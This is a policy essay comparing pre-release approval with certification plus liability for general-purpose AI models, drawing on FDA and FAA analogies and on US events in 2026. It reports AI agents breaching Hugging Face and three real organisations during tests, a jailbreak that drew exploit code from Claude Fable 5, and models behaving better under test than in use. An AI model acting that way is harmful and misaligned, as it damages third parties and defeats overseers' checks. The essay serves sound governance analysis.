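# Pre-release approval or certification with liability: two ways to govern the release of general-purpose AI models

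## Two ways to govern the release of an AI model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks, and companies build them into many products, so they have no single intended use. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, through an online service or by publishing its weights (its trained parameters). A government can regulate release in two broad ways. It can forbid release until a public authority has approved the model. Or it can leave the decision to the developer, rely on independent bodies to certify models that meet a safety standard, and make the developer pay for the harm its model causes.

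### One model under each regime

A hypothetical company is two weeks from releasing a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. The model also finds security holes in other people's software better than anything before it. The company has trained it to refuse to help users break into computer systems. Testers posing as criminals got past the refusals in 6 of 400 attempts, and the managers disagree about whether that rate is low enough.

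Under pre-release approval, the company needs the authority's permission to release the model, whatever its managers think. It sends the authority its test results, a description of its safeguards and whatever else the rules demand. The company carries the burden of proof, so the authority can refuse if the evidence is thin. Officials may repeat the tests or ask for new ones, and the two weeks become however long that takes. If the authority refuses, the company can't release the model, but it can strengthen the model's refusals and apply again, ask for a narrower permission (access for vetted security firms, say) or go to court. If the authority approves the model and a gang later uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the authority can revoke its permission, but a rule about permission doesn't determine whether the hospital gets any money.

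Under certification with liability, the company decides whether to release the model, based on whatever evidence satisfies its managers. It would probably hire a certifier, usually a private firm, to test the model against a published standard. Suppose the standard allows 2 failures in 400 and the certifier refuses to certify the model. The company can still release it on the planned day, but without a certificate it may lose cautious customers and pay more for insurance. In some designs, it also faces a harsher liability rule.

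After the gang attacks, the hospital sues the company. Under negligence, the hospital wins only if it proves that the company took too little care, so the trial centres on the 6 in 400. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however much care it took. Unlike everyone who judged the model earlier, the court knows what happened, but it rules only after the hospital's computers have gone down.

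Pre-release approval generally means that a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it, based on evidence the developer must supply. Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a model or developer meets a standard. In its pure form, certification is voluntary, and uncertified models may still go on the market. Post-market liability is the developer's duty, enforced by courts, to compensate people harmed after release. A legislature can combine these three mechanisms in almost any way.

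| Rule before release | Developer owes victims compensation | Developer owes them nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No check | It releases at will and pays for harm | It releases at will and victims bear the loss |
| Voluntary certification | Uncertified release is lawful; a certificate may soften the liability rule | The certificate only informs buyers |
| Compulsory certification | A certifier can stop the release; the developer still pays for harm | The certifier's yes ends the developer's exposure |
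| Approval by an authority | The authority can stop the release; the developer still pays for harm | The authority's yes ends the developer's exposure |

Compulsory certification is closer to pre-release approval than its name suggests, because a company still needs permission to release a model lawfully. The main difference is that the permission usually comes from a private firm with clients rather than a government agency.

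### From training to release

A developer first trains the model by running large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its weights until the outputs are good. The result is a very large file of numbers. The developer then trains the model further to follow some instructions and refuse others, and tests it repeatedly.

Then the company's own staff start using the model, often well before any outsider does. A rule tied to release does not cover this stage, although the model may already have access to the company's computers and the internet. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from June 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

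Developers often release a model in stages. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026 and to the public later, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). GPT-5.6 is a closed model, so users can reach it only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. This lets the developer monitor use, change the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests.

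Closed models also keep changing after release. Developers retrain them, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, so the model in use eventually differs from the one that an official or a certifier examined. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would require a government review before first release and another after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Applying that rule would require someone to decide which modifications are substantial.

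The harder problem for any examiner is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for a stated purpose, so the manufacturer knows which patients to recruit for its trials and what to measure. Standards for a single-purpose algorithm can work the same way. *An FDA for Algorithms*, by the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017), suggested requiring 95 per cent statistical confidence that a self-driving system has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure taken from American roads in 2012. For software that screens job applicants, it proposed a limit on how far the favoured pool may under-represent any protected group. Both standards measure a known kind of failure in a known activity. A general-purpose model may both draft contracts and look for security holes, so it has no single activity, comparable to miles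 driven, over which to count failures.

The contrast with medicines is one of degree. Tutt points out that Rogaine, the hair-growth treatment, was first sold as a drug for high blood pressure. But the FDA's method has limits even for medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Merlin Stein, who co-wrote a report on the agency for the Ada Lovelace Institute, said it works mainly for risks that clinical trials can reveal. Stein and his co-author, Connor Dunlop, would have a central regulator examine the general-purpose model, while the existing regulators for medicine, transport and so on would examine the products that companies build on it. That seems sensible, but the central regulator would have to judge a model before anyone knows how people will use it.

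### The proposals, 2016 to 2023

Both regimes had advocates before today's models existed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Matthew Scherer (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban the others. Developers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while everyone in an uncertified system's supply chain would face strict liability. Scherer thought that an agency with the power to ban systems would stifle innovation. He also doubted that it could know enough to decide which systems to ban, since the few people who understand a young technology can earn more in industry, and using systems in public may be the only way to learn which are harmful.

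Tutt drew the opposite conclusion a year later. He argued that careful design, including extensive testing before sale, can prevent many of the harms, and that court action after the harm is too crude a way to keep unsafe algorithms off the market. The agency he proposed would set standards and require disclosure. Certain algorithms in certain applications would also need its approval before anyone could distribute or sell them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions, such as approving a cruise-control system for motorways only, and could punish a company that marketed an algorithm without approval.

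Tutt wanted to exempt the vast majority of algorithms and scrutinize only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types. He sketched a scale that runs from "white box" programs, which follow fixed instructions, through "black box" algorithms, whose emergent properties make them hard or impossible to predict or explain, up to systems that improve themselves. Today's general-purpose models would all rank as "black box" or higher, so the exemption would do little to spare them scrutiny.

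Tutt argues against relying on lawsuits because buyers cannot judge such algorithms without expert help, victims may be unable to trace an injury to the algorithm or to any person behind it, and some possible injuries are very grave. He supports this with the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer sold a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. Tutt advises creating an agency for algorithms before they cause a similar disaster. The FDA example shows the danger of selling unchecked products, but it is one-sided evidence for requiring approval, because patients who die while a good drug awaits approval cause no comparable scandal.

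The idea moved from law reviews into politics in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences. He wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent experts to audit the results. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed requiring a government licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, and potentially to develop them at all. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, reprints both passages beside an objection from Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called licensing a recipe for technological stagnation.

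The agency Tutt proposed in 2017 would have approved an algorithm for a particular use. The 2023 proposals instead licensed the model, or the developer's whole effort, once its capabilities passed a threshold, and Altman proposed testing for dangerous abilities rather than for safety in a particular job. This avoids the problem that a general-purpose model has no specific intended use to evaluate. But it also leaves out half of what the FDA asks, since a model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still be useless, or subtly harmful, in a clinic.

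Scherer conceded that a rigorous regime modeled on the FDA's might be necessary if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk, a point that advocates of liability tend not to mention.

### Irreversibility, information and autonomy

That concession depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A developer can switch off a closed model, but this doesn't undo a theft or injury the model has already helped cause. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall every copy. The case for checking models before release is stronger when mistakes are harder to reverse, and Dunlop makes this argument against testing models on the general public.

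A developer knows far more about its model than regulators, customers or victims do (information asymmetry). Dunlop values approval because it gives the regulator a fixed moment to demand that information. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that companies produced much of what we know about drugs only because they needed it to enter the market. Lawyers in a damages suit can also force developers to disclose documents, but Scherer observes that they focus on the feature that caused the harm and may never examine the model's wider risks.

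User autonomy, by contrast, is a reason to prefer voluntary certification. An adult who understands the risks may reasonably want a model that an official would refuse to approve, and certification leaves that choice to them. This argument is strong when the user bears the risk, but much weaker when the risk falls on someone who never agreed to it, such as a hospital.

### The law in December 2026

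In the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no federal statute makes the release of a general-purpose model depend on approval or a certificate. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary government access to new models and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. In practice the government has gone further. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, therefore calls this de facto licensing. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,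 2026) compares three more ambitious federal proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI draft would combine a power to block release with liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus there on which ideas could become law, and President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

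## How pre-release approval works and what it can miss

### The procedure

A law that requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, must specify which tests the developer has to run, what it has to file and how officials decide. The FDA has dealt with these questions for drugs since 1938, and most proposals for AI start from its approach.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation*, define approval regulation by two powers. The regulator can require a company to test its product, and it can forbid the next step, usually sale, if it finds the results unsatisfactory. Many rules grant only the first power. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results but didn't let officials block a model because of them.

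A drug company first tests its compound on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission for each phase of trials on people, and the agency can take up to 30 days to review each request, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving advanced AI models. The early trials check for basic toxicity in healthy people, and the later ones check whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The company and the agency agree on an "end point", the result that will count as success, such as survival or a quicker stand-in like a shrinking tumour. The company then files all its results in an enormous dossier. A review team has six to ten months to examine it, and has wide powers to inspect and ask questions. The agency approves the drug, refuses it, or approves it with conditions such as further trials. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and can change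 the label or take the drug off the market.

An authority for AI could follow the same steps, choosing the tests itself and attaching conditions to an approval, such as limited access or a duty to monitor use.

### The decision rule

The authority can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets out a model that does more harm than good, and a false refusal holds back one that would do more good than harm. Let p be the chance that the model is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. An authority that wants the best result on average should approve the model if

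p × L < (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

Suppose that the possible benefit, B, is $10 billion and the possible loss, L, is $400 billion. The authority should then approve the model only if the probability of harm, p, is below 10/410, or about 2.4 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected benefit is $9.8 billion and the expected loss is $8 billion, so approval is worthwhile. At 3 per cent, the expected benefit is $9.7 billion and the expected loss is $12 billion. The authority should refuse this model even though it is 97 per cent likely to do good, because the possible loss is forty times the possible benefit.

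| Release | B | L | Approve if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, modest possible harm | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| To everyone, large possible harm | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| To everyone, catastrophic possible harm | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |
| To vetted security firms only | 3 | 40 | 7% |

The last row shows how conditions can justify a release that the authority would otherwise refuse. Suppose that restricting the model to vetted firms cuts the possible loss from 400 to 40 and the benefit from 10 to 3. If p is 5 per cent, the authority should refuse a general release, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the expected benefit of 9.5. But it should allow the restricted release, because the expected loss of 2 is less than the expected benefit of 2.85.

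A failure rate in a test is only one piece of evidence about p, the probability that the model is harmful. In the earlier hypothetical example, testers got past the model's refusals in 6 of 400 attempts, or 1.5 per cent. This doesn't mean that the model is 1.5 per cent likely to be harmful. If every attempt has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, a gang that tries 100 times has a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Whether the model is harmful then depends on what the gang can do with the answer and how many such gangs there are, so officials have to consider both when they estimate p.

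The rule also oversimplifies refusal by treating it as final and worth exactly zero, which leaves out anything the authority might gain by waiting to learn more.

### How strong the evidence should be

Regulators usually set a pass mark for a test rather than estimate p directly. In a conventional drug trial, the pass mark gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. This is the chance that a bad product passes, whereas p is the chance that a product that has passed is bad. The figure's closeness to the 2.4 per cent above is a coincidence.

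The two can differ a lot, because p also depends on how many bad products companies submit. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 200 of them harmful. A test passes 90 per cent of the harmless models and 10 per cent of the harmful ones, so 720 harmless and 20 harmful models pass. The chance that a model that passes is harmful is then 20 in 740, or 2.7 per cent. With B = 10 and L = 400, the authority should refuse even the models that pass, which makes the test pointless. If the test passed only 5 per cent of the harmful models, p would fall to 1.4 per cent and approval would make sense.

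The right pass mark depends on what is at stake. When L is 400, a test breaks even if it passes 9 per cent of the harmful models. If L were 40, it would break even at 90 per cent, so almost any test would do.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) does this kind of calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. It uses data on the burden of each disease to compare the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one, then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, the best design accepts a 23.9 to 27.8 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass, roughly ten times the standard 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best design accepts a chance of only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the standard threshold is too lax.

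The reasoning is clearest in an earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer will almost certainly die without a new treatment, so approving an ineffective drug does them little harm, while rejecting a good one does them a great deal. In this version, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best threshold at 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They also argued that trial size should depend on how many people the decision will affect, so a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one for 10,000. The standard threshold does not account for the severity of the disease or the number of patients. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the designers of clinical trials took it from other industries, especially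 manufacturing, where rejecting a good product matters far less.

The same argument counts against a single pass mark for all AI models. A model that can find security holes in hospital software should face a stricter test than one that can't, and an unusually useful model should face a somewhat more lenient one. But the calculation requires values for B and L, and nobody has done the equivalent of a burden-of-disease study for general-purpose models, so an authority would have to guess the values and the developer would dispute them.

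Some statistical methods estimate something like p. Bayesian analysis combines a trial's data with a starting estimate, often based on earlier trials, to give the chance that a treatment works. The FDA issued guidance on using it for medical devices in 2010 but held off for drugs until recently, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The FDA's guidance for drugs now covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. For a new AI model, the starting estimate would have to come from its predecessors. That is reasonable for a small improvement, but the estimate is weakest when a model can do something none of its predecessors could, and the authority most needs a good estimate in those cases.

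### Blame, and the case for having a gate

So far we have assumed that the authority weighs false approvals and false refusals by the harm each causes, but officials have reasons to worry more about false approvals. After a false approval, journalists can find the victims, and a congressional committee can ask who approved the product. Most people who lose out from a false refusal never learn that the product would have helped them.

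The FDA learned the same lesson from its own history. It refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. The AI Now Institute recounts that this refusal shaped how the public saw the agency and helped justify giving it more power. No agency has gained power in this way by approving a good drug quickly. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that current drug standards put more weight on avoiding the approval of ineffective drugs than on avoiding the rejection of effective ones.

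Even a modest bias can change the outcome. If officials triple the weight of a loss from a false approval, they treat L as 1,200 instead of 400 and require p to be below 0.8 per cent.

Regulators also face pressure to approve. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and Congress later created faster routes to approval after industry lobbying. An official who refused a model from one of the largest AI companies would face objections the same day from the company, its investors and quite possibly the White House. The bias towards refusal may therefore be weaker for AI than for drugs.

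The main reply to complaints about false refusals comes from the AI Now Institute, which argues that the approval requirement makes companies produce evidence. When AI companies attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), they choose the methods and the measures of success, and they look for risks without checking whether the product works. An FDA application must show both safety and effectiveness. The agency also analyzes the company's data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion.

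Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies test more when a regulator can veto a release, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would have demanded of themselves. Companies also need the regulator's approval for later products. New drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable drug company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

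The incentive fades once the company has its approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Fines may not make up for the leverage the regulator loses after approval. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

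This is good evidence that requiring approval in advance produces information, and that promises to produce it later are less reliable. An authority could collect most of this information without being strict. If it refused incomplete or dishonest applications and approved nearly all the others, it would make far fewer false refusals than a strict authority would.

### Where general-purpose models fit badly

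Carpenter and Ezell ask what made approval workable for drugs and whether those conditions hold for the most advanced AI models. In several respects, the conditions don't hold. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval has been a good policy for drugs.

The FDA learns more about a drug from every patient who takes it, because they all take the same molecule. An AI model comes in many versions, so officials may learn little about one company's version from an accident involving another's. It is also hard to say in advance which models need approval, because no simple measurement captures how dangerous a model is.

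One company may train a model and others may build products on it, and all of them affect the risk. An authority might therefore want to approve the products as well as the model, but product makers often know less about the model than its developer does and have less money for testing. The AI Now Institute would focus on the products because an authority can check whether a hiring tool works, but nobody can list every harm that might come from the underlying model. For the model itself, the institute would require documentation and draw on financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

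The lack of known risks is, I think, the most serious of these problems for the decision rule.

Regulators know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have measured how often and how severely. Carpenter and Ezell describe two deeper kinds of ignorance about AI. Officials may be able to name a possible harm but have no basis for estimating its probability (Knightian uncertainty), or the harm may be one that nobody has imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models can have similar gaps, and a model may also behave better when tested than in use.

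Suppose that experts can say only that p lies between 0.5 and 10 per cent. The limit of 2.4 per cent falls within that range, so the rule doesn't determine whether the model can be released, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under pre-release approval, the developer has failed to make its case and can't release the model, whereas under voluntary certification it can. Much of the dispute over the two regimes is about what should happen in this situation. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the crudest solution, refusing a model whenever someone can imagine a horrific outcome.

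Enforcement is the other large obstacle. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures to these agencies every quarter. AI developers share much less and may not write down some of their internal tests. A small laboratory could build a model without telling anyone, and a large one could move to a country with looser rules.

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could become workable. Officials could watch developers more closely if training stayed so expensive that only a few companies could afford it. The operators of large data centres could also notice big training runs that a developer hadn't reported. And governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and compulsory reporting, and learn from them. Drug regulation in the United States developed this way. A 1906 law let the federal government act against drugs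 already on sale, a 1938 law let it block drugs before sale, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Countries also don't always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once had looser drug regulation than the United States but moved towards the American standard.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the weakness of this gradual approach. Drug regulation advanced by learning from disasters. If the first AI disaster is far worse than the poisoning that led to the 1938 law, regulators may have little opportunity to apply the lesson.

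### A gate before training and a gate before release

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would supervise a model from its design onwards. The scheme would cover any model whose training will take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no model had reached when the report came out. Developers would need official permission at several points, most importantly before training and before deployment.

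To get permission to train a model, the developer describes the model, its training data and the planned schedule, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. It also predicts how capable the model will be at various points during training. These predictions determine how much security the developer needs. It has a reason to be accurate, because overestimating means paying for unnecessary security and underestimating may lead officials to pause the training. Requiring approval before training is partly meant to prevent theft, since anyone who steals the finished weights can use the model whether or not an authority approves its release.

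While the model is training, officials and the developer list the requirements for deployment and plan an experiment to test each one. In aviation, the equivalent requirements are very specific. After take-off, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from a height of 400 feet, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual aircraft get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The developer runs the experiments and, once officials accept the results, receives a document that states how it may deploy the model and which safeguards it must maintain.

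The procedure is clear, but aviation can supply such a list because engineers know what an aircraft has to do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list for AI, and finding experiments that reliably test each item, are among the plan's main difficulties. The early gate depends less on knowing what a model has to do, because officials can check whether a data centre is secure without foreseeing every use of the model.

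### Release as the trigger

The FDA can veto a drug when a company wants to market it. As Carpenter and Ezell note, this works partly because an unsold drug usually harms no one. An AI model, however, can do damage before its developer releases it to anyone.

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them an internal model, had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026)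 dates the earliest of these tests to April.

None of these breaches resulted from a decision to release a model, so a rule that applied only to release would not have prevented them. It might have made such accidents more likely, because an authority that wants evidence about dangerous abilities will require more tests of them, and these incidents happened during such tests.

Drug regulation deals with this problem by treating trials as hazardous in themselves, so a company needs permission before it gives a new compound to people. An AI authority could likewise set conditions for the riskiest tests, such as how the developer must isolate the model and who must monitor the test. The training permission in *Certified Safe* could include such conditions, because it covers safety measures during training and early testing. But permission alone would achieve little, because both companies had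 meant their tests to be safe. Officials would have to inspect the actual arrangements.

Internal use is harder to police than release. Insurers and pharmacists are likely to notice an unapproved drug before it reaches patients, but a developer can use an unapproved model to write its own software without needing a customer or an insurer. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among its five main challenges and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

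There is no obvious earlier trigger either. The start of a large training run is easy to define and fairly easy to detect, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger and becomes a worse one as methods improve. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A trigger based on abilities would follow the danger more closely, but officials can't know a model's abilities until someone has trained and tested it.

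Requiring approval before release can still help prevent criminal misuse, because criminals generally need access to a model to misuse it, and release gives them that access. But the incidents show that approval at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

### Changes after approval

A review at release also comes too early to catch some risks, because developers keep changing their models. The American AI Security Act would require another review after any substantial modification, but the risks from smaller changes can add up. Suppose a developer updates its model 26 times a year, and each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of making the model harmful. No single update looks substantial, but together they have a 2.6 per cent chance of making the model harmful, which is above the 2.4 per cent limit in the earlier example.

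The possible loss from an approved model can grow without any change to its weights, for example when a company connects the model to customers' email and bank accounts. An authority that looked only for retraining would miss such changes.

The FDA faces the same problem with AI in medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for an AI device should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

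Similarly, a developer of a closed general-purpose model could promise to repeat the authority's tests after every update, publish the update only if the results were no worse, and apply for approval again before giving the model a new kind of tool. This would be far quicker than a full review and would catch many accidental failures.

But the FDA's version depends on the device having an intended use, and the planned changes must stay within that use. The manufacturer of a tumour detector can check after each update that it still finds tumours. The developer of a general-purpose model can repeat only the tests thought of at the time of approval, so an update that made the model better at biology might pass a plan written with cyberattacks in mind.

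For open-weight models, even this much isn't possible, because the developer can only make promises about its own updates. An authority would have to judge such a model as if someone had already removed its refusals.

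## Approval of general-purpose models in the United States and China

The United States and China have both kept finished AI models from the public, though neither reviews models the way the FDA reviews drugs. In June 2026, American officials forced one leading model off the market and delayed another, although no statute required the models to have government approval. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

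### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer networks against hackers who use AI, but section 3 concerns new models. It introduces a category, the "covered frontier model", based only on how good a model is at cyber operations such as finding and exploiting security holes. A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category. The text in the Federal Register contains no threshold, but Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and set one. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government systems, consults other officials and then decides which models cross the threshold.

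Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If it will, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" chosen by the developer and the government. These partners get the model before the public does so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long this early access can last, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than a month before releasing the model to everyone.

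Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls, and rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. A developer can therefore refuse the review, but the order does not protect it if officials then use a different power against its model.

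The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about the most capable models would also make government systems a target for attackers.

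### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards to test them.

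On 12 June, the US government issued a directive to Anthropic that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern, and officials had so far described their evidence only verbally.

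The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed little danger. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from competitors, several found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same exploit.

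If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm. The possible loss, L, in the decision rule should include only the harm that a model adds, and attackers could already get this help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Officials also had reason to worry about more than the report's examples. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had that ability. The Amazon researchers hadn't got past all of them, but officials had to decide whether their method was a sign that someone could.

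On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

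Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard as well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any authority for mandatory preclearance.

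This was a withdrawal, though, not a refusal of pre-release approval. Anthropic had released Fable without needing permission, and the government acted three days later on information from another company. The case also shows the limits of testing before release, since thousands of hours of attacks, some with the government's help, hadn't settled how much a narrow jailbreak should matter. Anthropic complained that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone, because every known safeguard has some weakness of this kind.

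### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The request delayed general release by at least 12 days.

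This is closer to pre-release approval, because the government acted before the public could use the model. No known legal order prevented OpenAI from going ahead, and the company had said in early June that it would take part in the voluntary reviews. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had strong reason to take a request from the same government seriously. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

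Neither company could have consulted the framework the order called for, because officials didn't finish it until about the end of July. The administration was deciding who could use new models before it had settled its procedure for doing so.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but declined to publish it. Most of what is known comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a company slightly behind the leaders may not know whether its model is covered. According to Fortune (2026), the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access during the review,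 and the developer's employees may face limits on using it.

The framework exempts open-weight models, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) found that it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exemption covers Kimi K3 and Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies probably wouldn't have joined a voluntary review anyway, since they have little reason to want the American government's goodwill. Still, the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights and officials would learn the most by examining such a model before its release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

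Some developers of open models dislike the exemption for a different reason. They fear that customers will prefer closed models if the government appears to have approved them. A voluntary, secret review can still work like a certificate, even though customers cannot find out what the model had to pass.

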